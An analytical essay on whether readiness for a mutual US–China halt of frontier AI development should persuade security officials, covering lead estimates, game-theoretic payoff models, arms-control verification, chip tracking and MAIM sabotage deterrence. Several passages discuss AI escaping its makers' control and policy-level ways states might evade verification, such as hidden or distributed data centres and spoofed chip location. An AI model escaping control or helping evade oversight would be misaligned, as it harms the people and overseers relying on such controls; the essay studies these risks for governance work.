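# Readiness for a Mutual AI Halt and the US–China Race: Does It Persuade National Security Officials?

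## What halt readiness means and why security officials reject unilateral pauses

Halt readiness is the capacity to stop developing the most advanced artificial intelligence on short notice. Governments would build the technical, legal and institutional means to do this before deciding whether to use them. Advocates of halt readiness include AI safety researchers and, since the summer of 2026, senior staff at the leading American AI companies. Many American security officials refuse to consider slowing AI because they expect China to carry on. That objection seems not to apply if Washington would stop only if China did too, but officials may still see the capacity to halt as a way for the United States to handicap itself.

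### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. US companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop these models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips in data centres. These chips and data centres, which also run the finished model, are called compute.

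A halt is a temporary or open-ended stop to training or developing frontier AI. In a unilateral pause, one country or company stops while its rivals continue. In a mutual halt, the United States and China both stop, and each has some way to check on the other, which arms controllers call verification. Pacing means developers deliberately slow down without necessarily stopping.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, described halt readiness early and in detail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) called it an "Off Switch", the infrastructure needed to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Governments would have to know where the advanced chips are and what they are being used for, hold the power to order a project to stop, and have a plan for emergencies. The paper listed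 most of these as open research questions, so the off switch was still a research programme in May 2025.

They saw too little political will for a halt and asked governments to preserve the option. "Building this capacity does not entail shutting down immediately," they wrote, and people could support it without sharing their view of the risks. They also claimed that the same capacity serves ordinary security aims. A government that can monitor frontier projects, judge what their models can do and enforce limits is better able to counter terrorists and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Even a government trying to win the race would want some of this capacity, because it too must protect its models from theft and know how far its rivals have progressed.

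That claim holds better for some parts of the switch than for others. Tracking chips and guarding models against theft fit easily into a strategy of staying ahead of China, but that strategy has no easy place for letting foreigners check American data centres or for a standing arrangement to shut American projects down.

An official who suspects that the switch is a first step towards a pause can find support in MIRI's own writing. Barnett and Scher hope for a global halt that might last decades, and MIRI's *Summary* of April 2026 describes a world that builds the switch and "then likely uses it". The *Summary* also allows for a short pause in the United States alone, as leverage for a global one, if Washington were confident that other countries' technology posed no threat yet.

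### The case against stopping alone

Security officials who reject a unilateral pause start from the belief that AI will decide military and economic power. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance said, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

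The larger fear is of AI that far surpasses human experts at everything. Barnett and Scher describe a plan, which they reject as reckless, for the United States to build such a system first. If the system obeyed its makers, the United States could use it to shut down competing projects and perhaps force other nations to accept an American-led order. An official can easily see that China could do the same if it got there first, which might leave the United States permanently behind.

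China also might not pause just because America did. Christian Catalini, an economist, saw no reason for Beijing to hold back while American companies slowed down, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. American export controls, which restrict chip sales, would not stop China from advancing during a pause either. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the congressional commission on economic and security relations with China, found that Chinese laboratories were innovating close to the frontier despite severe shortages of compute.

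The speed of AI progress is another reason officials reject a unilateral pause. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* estimated that the length of task AI models can reliably complete was doubling about every four months, and described AI doing a growing share of the work of building AI. If that continues, the side with the better models will improve them faster, and a lead of a few months could grow until the other side cannot catch up. Anthropic favours having the option to pause, but concedes that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead."

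If the United States leads by seven months and Chinese developers keep up their pace, a six-month American pause would cut the lead to one month, and a one-year pause would leave the United States five months behind.

An American pause would also slow Chinese developers to some extent, a point in its favour that the sum leaves out. Some of their progress depends on distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. Nobody knows how large the slowdown would be, and an official responsible for national defence has little reason to count on it.

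### How long the lead is

The research group Epoch AI maintains an index that combines results from many tests into a single score for each model. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6, almost exactly what OpenAI's o4-mini had scored on its release in April. The margin of error on the DeepSeek score spans about six points, though, so a lag stated in months is less precise than it looks.

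The US government has its own estimate. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and on 1 May CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference:

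p = σ(θ − δ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fitted these quantities to results from 35 models on 16 sets of tests, then compared the American and Chinese trends over time. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

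The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own published results implied a lag of about two months. On a private programming test, which developers could not have prepared for, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. On one mathematics competition, it found the two models nearly level, at 97% and 100%. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which is a good reason to prefer its estimate of the lag to DeepSeek's.

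Estimates of America's AI lead over China diverged after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model beat the best American ones in a ranking of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described policymakers who had until then taken comfort in a lead of six to 12 months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional view that China was six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

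But Kimi K3 trailed the leading models on tests of hacking ability, which matter more to a security official than web design. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute and CAISI had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. Across 41 exploit-writing tasks, it never took full control of the target program, while the leading models did so in about 20.

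Later estimates fall between these extremes. The AI commentator Zvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind, and most likely six. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the gap might grow to up to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

These figures mostly describe publicly available models. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased systems, and the lead in those could be longer or shorter. The exact lead matters less to the argument about pausing than its rough size, because MIRI thinks the safety research that would justify ending a halt may take decades, far longer than a lead of four or nine months.

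### Two requests in 2026

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote about recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build its own successor. They said that Anthropic had not reached that point but might do so sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its software in May, and the typical engineer was contributing eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though they warned that the second figure overstates the real gain in productivity.

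They thought it would be good for the world to have the option "to slow or ..." so that society and safety research could catch up. Anthropic undertook to help build the systems that a credible slowdown would need. It said that if those systems existed, it expected to slow or pause, provided that other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Favaro and Clark acknowledged that a mutual halt would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Somebody would have to decide what triggers the halt, what lifts it, and who adjudicates. Training runs are also far easier to hide than missile silos. They wrote that one company could pause alone immediately, but that this would only change who was in front.

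Anthropic worded its request carefully, asking for the option to pause AI development rather than for a pause. Fortune (2026) still reported that the company was "urging an industrywide pause in AI development".

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI progress could soon outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing. They did not mention China or ask anyone to slow down now.

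The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped with its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The list had passed 1,300 names by 4 August. That is a small part of the workforce. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a count, made soon after publication, of about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google.

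People signed the letter for different reasons. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). An official who agreed to build the tools could not tell from the letter how soon its supporters would push to use them.

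### What an official might be rejecting

An official who says no to "slowing AI" may be rejecting any of three steps, each with different drawbacks: slowing now, promising to slow later, or building the tools that slowing would require.

Slowing now gives up months of development whatever China does, and the full delay counts against the US lead. The October 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence comes close to this kind of demand. More than 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reported on it, and they wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely.

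A promise to slow down later requires little of the parties until the trigger comes. After that, its value depends on how they defined the trigger and whether each can see that the other has stopped. The danger for the United States is breakout, in which the other party resumes forbidden development, secretly or openly. Anthropic has made a conditional promise of this type, although it is a single company, specified no trigger and said only what it "expects" to do.

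Building the tools for a halt takes money and skilled people and may mean giving up some secrecy, but it hardly delays AI development. The July letter calls only for building these tools. Officials who reject that request need an argument other than lost months, such as that inspections would expose American secrets, or that a government able to halt AI development will come under pressure to do so.

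Some of these tools would apply only within the United States. Congress could give an agency the power to suspend a training run, and American companies could agree among themselves on when to slow down, both without China's agreement. In September 2026, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, in a statement released through the New York State Assembly (2026). "Mutually" here refers to agreement among companies, and state lawmakers have no authority over DeepSeek.

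Tools that also bind China need far more: a shared definition of what must stop, some way to see what Chinese data centres are doing, and Chinese consent to both. Halt readiness that the two countries share and use only for halts that bind both can be called mutual standby capacity. Ball suggested that an agreement could begin with the United States and China alone, which would shorten the negotiation but leave all three requirements in place. The American tools could be ready years before the shared ones. Until the shared tools exist, Washington could order and confirm only an American halt.

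## Strategic models: when readiness for a mutual halt is not a concession

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to test the objection that China will keep going. In the simplest models, two countries each choose to halt or race. Analysts mostly disagree about which of two games the United States and China are playing.

### Two games

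In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer a mutual halt to a mutual race. If the US–China race fits this model, the case against halting is stronger than the one officials usually make. They need not predict that China will keep going, because the United States would do better by racing even if China stopped. The same is true for China, so neither could rely on the other's promise to halt unless something changed the payoffs.

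In an assurance game, sometimes called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, each side prefers to halt if the other halts and to race if the other races. A mutual halt and a mutual race are both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone. In this game, the objection holds only if China is likely enough to race, so it would fail given good evidence that China would halt.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out for the research organisation RAND what separates the two games. In their model each country chooses a normal or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first country to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for dangers such as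 losing control of the AI or war between the great powers. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and an assurance game when c is the larger. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while the other does not: the extra chance of coming first, multiplied by the advantage of coming first. If A were 10, B were 2 and x were 0.25, that gain would be 2, and any shared cost above 2 would make mutual restraint stable.

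An official could accept this formula and still reject a halt. The model's slower path is ordinary development, so the model describes pacing better than stopping. It also assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards, but Washington cannot be sure that Beijing assigns the same value to c.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the web forum LessWrong, compares racing with not building superintelligence at all. Let W be the value of winning the race and D the size of the loss if the winner's AI escapes control. The game becomes an assurance game once the chance of losing control exceeds

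W / (W + D)

A 10% chance of catastrophe is enough if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% is enough if it is 99 times as bad.

The harm of losing the race to China does not appear in this formula because the type of game depends on whether a country would race against a rival that had stopped, and it could not lose to such a rival. But fear of losing strongly affects how sure a country must be of its rival before it halts.

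### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose the United States gets a payoff of 3 if both countries halt, 2.5 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it halts alone. Racing alone is worth less than a mutual halt because an American AI that escaped control would harm Americans too.

Let q be the chance that China halts. Halting is worth 3q to the United States, and racing is worth 2.5q + 2(1 − q). Halting is the better choice only if q exceeds 80%. An official who put the chance at 70% would be right to refuse to halt, even though both countries would be better off if both halted.

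Now suppose that the United States could detect a Chinese breach and resume quickly. It would lose some ground but would not lose the race, so the payoff for halting alone rises from 0 to 1.5. Halting is now worth 3q + 1.5(1 − q), and the threshold falls to 50%. The threshold falls because a breach would do the United States less harm, even though China is no more trustworthy than before.

If racing while the other country halts is worth 4, perhaps because it would bring lasting military dominance, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. It would get 4 instead of 3 if China halted, and 2 instead of 1.5 if China raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and being able to resume quickly does not change it.

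| Assumption | US payoff for racing alone | US payoff for halting alone | Halting pays if the chance that China halts exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.5 | 0 | 80% |
| Quick detection and resumption | 2.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Larger prize for racing alone | 4 | 0 or 1.5 | Never |

The last row assumes that the United States could keep everything it gained by racing, but that advantage might not last if China noticed and resumed racing too. Abraham and colleagues examine this possibility in a second version of their model, in which the countries choose repeatedly until someone builds AGI. If one country accelerates, its rival accelerates from then on. That threat can sustain restraint if restraint brings better returns than a mutual race in the rounds before AGI arrives, and if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. When AGI is close, little time remains to punish a country that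 breaks the halt. Officials who expect decisive AI within months therefore have reason to doubt that the threat of a resumed race would hold China back.

### What readiness is worth before a halt

Halt readiness resembles a financial option, whose holder pays now for the right, but not the duty, to do something later. In the example, with quick resumption and a 90% chance that China complies, halting is worth 2.85 and racing 2.45, a difference of 0.4. The United States would halt only if the trigger occurred. If the chance of that is 25%, readiness is worth up to 0.1, before subtracting the cost of building and maintaining it. For comparison, a mutual halt is worth 1 more than a mutual race.

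If the trigger came and China looked less than 50% likely to comply, Washington would keep racing and would have lost only what it spent on readiness. Advocates can therefore say that readiness is not a concession, because it gives Washington another option without removing any. Without readiness, Washington might be unable to halt on acceptable terms even if it were nearly certain that China would comply. The 0.1 is an upper limit partly because governments might improvise a halt in an emergency, which would make preparing for one less valuable.

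### What a hawk would dispute

A hawk who believes that superintelligence would settle the contest with China for good would rate racing alone well above 3. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing on the hawk's own assumptions. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, China would have reason to attack an American project before it finished. A system able to defeat any army would also threaten the country that built it if it escaped control. Whoever did control it would have the means to overturn American democracy.

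In the model, mutual restraint has a payoff of 10 and a mutual race has a payoff of 1. The paper's text implies 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone, although the printed table reverses these two. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the chance that China does the same exceeds about 11%. The threshold is so low because the payoff for mutual restraint is set so high, and a hawk could choose a different value.

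Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a rational government would build superintelligence despite the danger. The government believes there is a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the government holds back. Since it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, it goes ahead. So even their argument requires some assurance that China will not build superintelligence.

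America's lead complicates the payoffs further. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard who either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause, with none. It sets the value of a safe victory at 1 and measures the harm from catastrophe, C, on the same scale. If the two sides are level, the winner takes everything, and the technology is fairly predictable, the paper's formulas make a mutual pause stable once C exceeds about 1.6. Above about 8.9, each side would pause even if the other raced.

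A large lead changes the result. If the frontrunner would win 90% of the time at equal effort, the same formulas imply that it pauses on its own once C passes about 1. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.7, because it can overtake only while the leader is holding back. Roussel and colleagues call the range between these two values "Subversion". It is close to what American officials fear, which is that a responsible leader stops and a less cautious rival catches up. Halt readiness is supposed to let the leader restart if it sees the rival racing, but the leader in this model moves only once and cannot restart.

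Roussel and colleagues think the world is moving towards conditions in which a moratorium would serve each state's interest. They cite American opinion polls, warnings by scientists, and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. That evidence shows growing concern, but not that leaders in Washington or Beijing think the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the benefits of supremacy. The model's assumptions also favour a pause. In it, a country that pauses still develops superintelligence eventually, in perfect safety, and after a mutual pause the leader has the same odds of winning as before. A halt lasting decades, like the one MIRI has in mind, might not preserve America's lead.

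The hawk could also doubt that the United States would resume quickly. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on an opponent's violations and, to protect the arms control process, keeps observing agreements long after the other side has stopped. If there were only an even chance that Washington would act in time, the payoff for halting alone in the example would average 0.75, and the threshold would rise from 50% to about 71%. Safeguards, past presidents' pledges to stay ready to resume, address this doubt only if the government is willing to use them.

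The chance of a trigger is also open to dispute. The value of readiness is proportional to that chance, so readiness is worth 0.02 if the chance is 5% and 0.4 if the trigger is certain. An official who thinks the danger is science fiction will see little reason to pay for readiness, however well it might work.

The most damaging objection is to the assumption that readiness does not make a one-sided halt more likely. A frightened public or a new president might demand one once the tools exist. Halting alone lowers the US payoff by 2 compared with a mutual race, so if readiness raised the chance of a one-sided halt by five percentage points, the expected loss would cancel the whole 0.1 gain. If the United States could resume quickly, the loss from halting alone would be only 0.5, and the chance would have to rise by 20 percentage points to cancel the gain.

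Nobody has measured this effect, which is likely to be greatest before the shared tools are ready. Congress could reduce it by barring agencies from ordering a general halt until they had confirmed that China was stopping too. But the United States could then not use the same power quickly in an emergency of its own.

### Why states rarely agree to inspections

The worked example assumes that the United States would detect a breach, but detection may depend on what each country lets the other see. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to limiting arms. Building weapons is expensive, so rivals ought to be able to agree to keep the same balance of power for less money. The usual explanation for their failure is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. A state can remove that fear by letting inspectors in, but the inspectors also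 learn things that would help their own side in a war.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and another watches it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating. It must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned, by attacking or arming, than keep the agreement. They express the first requirement roughly as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

In each period, a secret effort to arm succeeds with probability λ, and monitoring catches it with probability τ. S is the total gain from having an agreement, G is how much more a state gains by cheating successfully than by being caught and punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts later payoffs. The left side is what a state could lose by cheating, and the right side is what it could win. The faster a secret effort can succeed and the larger the gain from success, the better monitoring has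 to be. Frontier AI may be a hard case because a breakout could be quick and its result decisive.

One of Coe and Vaynman's results favours a halt. If being monitored did no military harm, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the honest state would learn of a breach at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement. In an online appendix, they let both sides arm and reach the same main results.

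That reasoning assumes that the agreement has not slowed the honest state's response. A country that had stopped its training runs and let its research teams disperse might need months to recover, so being able to restart quickly matters as much to the agreement as being able to detect cheating.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, so spies and newspapers could count them and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Civilian factories could build military aircraft, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections, partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

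In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites at any time. American officials then realised they could not accept this, because Soviet inspectors would see too much. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty succeeded with narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

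Iraq is the least encouraging of their cases. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, yet he obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the security office that protected him. He feared the inspections would help the United States overthrow him, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. If China refused to open a data centre, Washington would likewise not know whether China was hiding a forbidden training run or only military secrets.

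Citing Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Katzke and Futerman report that agreements are hardest to reach when military and civilian uses of a technology look alike and when the whole economy uses it. AI in general has both problems. They believe superintelligence is different because a project to build it would stand out from ordinary AI work and no economy would yet depend on the result. They suggest keeping the largest training clusters away from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit one without seeing the other.

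Their argument fits a distant superintelligence project better than the frontier AI of 2026. Companies already sell frontier models to businesses and governments, and can use the same chips to train and run them. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread a training run across many sites or needed much less compute.

### Deterrence by sabotage

An official who doubts that China would ever accept inspections can still try to restrain it through deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that each power deter the other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage its projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the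 capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking. They say states would break any treaty that lacked verification and the threat of force.

They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state would begin by spying on a rival's AI developers. It could then secretly corrupt training runs, openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and, as a last resort, bomb them. They believe this standoff already exists, because no country can protect a large above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take several extra years, and spies and hackers could still reach it.

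Sabotage can appeal to officials who oppose a halt, since it needs neither Chinese consent nor foreign inspectors. It also changes the payoffs. Suppose that racing alone is worth 4 to the United States, but that Chinese sabotage has an even chance of cutting this to 1.5. Racing alone is then worth 2.75 on average, less than the 3 from a mutual halt, so the threat of sabotage turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If the other payoffs stay the same and the United States can resume quickly, halting is the better choice when the chance that China halts exceeds about 67%.

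But an official who accepts MAIM has to accept that China may also be able to stop American development by force. The United States has the more advanced projects, so it may have more to lose from a rule that allows rivals to disable whoever is pulling ahead. An official who rejects a mutual halt because it would constrain the United States might well reject MAIM for the same reason.

The main objection is that neither side can see the other's progress well enough to know when to strike. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers (2025), argues that counting chips and data centres can miss advances in algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed far less computing power than they expected. Progress may also be too sudden to detect in time, and spread across too many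 laboratories to watch. A state that misses a breakthrough could lose everything, while one that mistakes a new cloud computing service for a superintelligence project could start a conflict. Each side might also attack early because it fears the other is about to.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage helps only if states can recognise a dangerous level of progress and interrupt it before anyone builds AI smarter than humans. Mazarr's RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against AI-enabled attack, without trying to slow anyone down.

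Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. Capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not strategists recommended it, so it is worth finding ways to keep the threats stable. *Superintelligence Strategy* had already suggested agreeing on what each step of escalation means, siting data centres far from cities, and using AI inspectors that report only whether a site is complying. Such inspectors do not exist yet, and Hendrycks and colleagues call them speculative.

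These replies give reasons to expect threats of sabotage, but they don't show that a government could detect a dangerous project in time, which a halt also requires. If American intelligence could spot a dangerous Chinese project early enough to disable it, it might also be able to police a halt with few inspectors or none, as navies once did with battleships. If it could not, sabotage would fail for the same reason as an unverified treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues include verification and "joint off-switches" among the measures that would make their standoff more stable, so a government that adopted their strategy would still find part of halt readiness useful.

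## Technical assessments: could a halt be shown to bind China?

Readiness for a mutual halt answers the security officials' objection only if Washington can tell that China has stopped. It would need to know where China's AI chips are, what its large data centres are doing and whether its researchers are continuing banned work in secret. Governments could start some of these checks now, but most methods for monitoring a working data centre without exposing its secrets do not exist yet.

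*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty with two limits that inspectors would have to check. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, the single steps of arithmetic that chips perform. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that many. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, widely used Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

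An H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the treaty's limit, and 10,000 chips would take about three days. Missing one small cluster would therefore do little harm, but missing a site with 10,000 chips would be a serious failure.

The draft has six stages, and the ban takes effect in the fourth. In the first two, the United States and China exchange information and open channels between officials. In the third, they negotiate the limits and test the checks. The last two cover safety research and the eventual building of superintelligence. The third stage comes closest to mutual standby capacity, because both countries would try out the checks before either had to stop.

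### Where the chips are

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors at the factories could record each chip and track it to a data centre. China's own chipmakers would have to accept the same monitoring.

Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), who start from that count in *How to Catch a GPU*, think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and sales records may not show where those ended up.

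Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

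Nobody had tried to hide those sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out, although hiding the larger number would be difficult. Their figures come from public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. *Additional research for Plan A*, a LessWrong post about a scenario for slowing AI, reports that its team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

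*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found that the sea would cool a large hidden cluster well, but technicians could hardly maintain it there. Meta's training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Teague and colleagues worry more about underground sites and data centres disguised as ordinary industry.

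A country could also train AI across many small sites linked over the internet. The draft treaty banned this, but its registration rule left such a network hard to detect. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes a tighter rule that would nearly double a cheater's costs. The network would need tens of thousands of sites, and any of the technicians maintaining them might reveal it.

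To be sure of what a site contains, inspectors have to go in, count the chips and install cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does similar work at nuclear sites, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive. A server can use a chip's response time to estimate how far away it is. But according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the response, so this method needs chips that are harder to tamper with.

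The draft treaty allows up to 20 short-notice inspections of suspicious sites per year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the treaty's governing council, whose first members are the United States and China, must approve each inspection by consensus, so Beijing could veto an inspection of a Chinese site.

### What the data centres are doing

The simplest way to verify that a data centre is not training a model is to switch it off and have inspectors confirm it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort. But it would also stop the AI services that businesses and governments run on the same chips. The draft treaty lets those services continue, so inspectors would have to distinguish running an old model from training a new one.

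One way to verify a halt is to limit the connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Engineers could cap the rate at which data flows in and out of each group of chips at a level that allows answers but not efficient training. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need to enter the data center but would not need to see any code.

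Inspectors could also account for the chips' time. The operator would declare what its chips had done, and inspectors would rerun a sample of the work to check the declaration. Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors can account for 95% of that time. In the remaining 360,000 chip-hours, chips running at 40% of top speed could perform about half as many operations as the draft treaty's limit for one training run. After two months, the unaccounted time would be enough to hide a banned run. Inspectors would need very accurate accounts or another method to combine with them.

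*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study led by RAND, proposes six such methods. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A complete version of any one method could verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. But Baker and colleagues expect cheaters could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The other three could begin with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work.

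Inspectors may also have to check what existing models are used for. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft in 2025, they thought that running the models of the time would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence, but Claude has since come to write most of Anthropic's new code. A country could stop training and still use its existing models to design better ones. To detect this, inspectors would need to examine what users ask the models to do, or trust software to do it for them. Scher and colleagues warn that such monitoring may become impossible if AI advances much further before an agreement, which is a reason to build the checks early.

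### Whether banned research continues

A limit on computing power loses its value if researchers keep finding ways to train AI with less of it. The amount needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two thirds each year. If that continued for two years, a hidden site with 10,000 chips could do what takes 90,000 today. The draft treaty therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

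*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to enforce a ban on such research, but none of them works for the smallest experiments. About half of the new techniques used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a serious project would eventually need more chips. Inspectors could review the code for training runs at monitored sites and look for techniques unknown before the halt. This would keep a secret laboratory from exploiting its discoveries in the largest data centres, although it could still use hidden ones.

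Governments can also monitor AI researchers. Perhaps tens of thousands have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the best means of finding secret projects, and suggests offering informants money and asylum for their families. An American official might reply that a Chinese engineer would risk far more by talking than an American would. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

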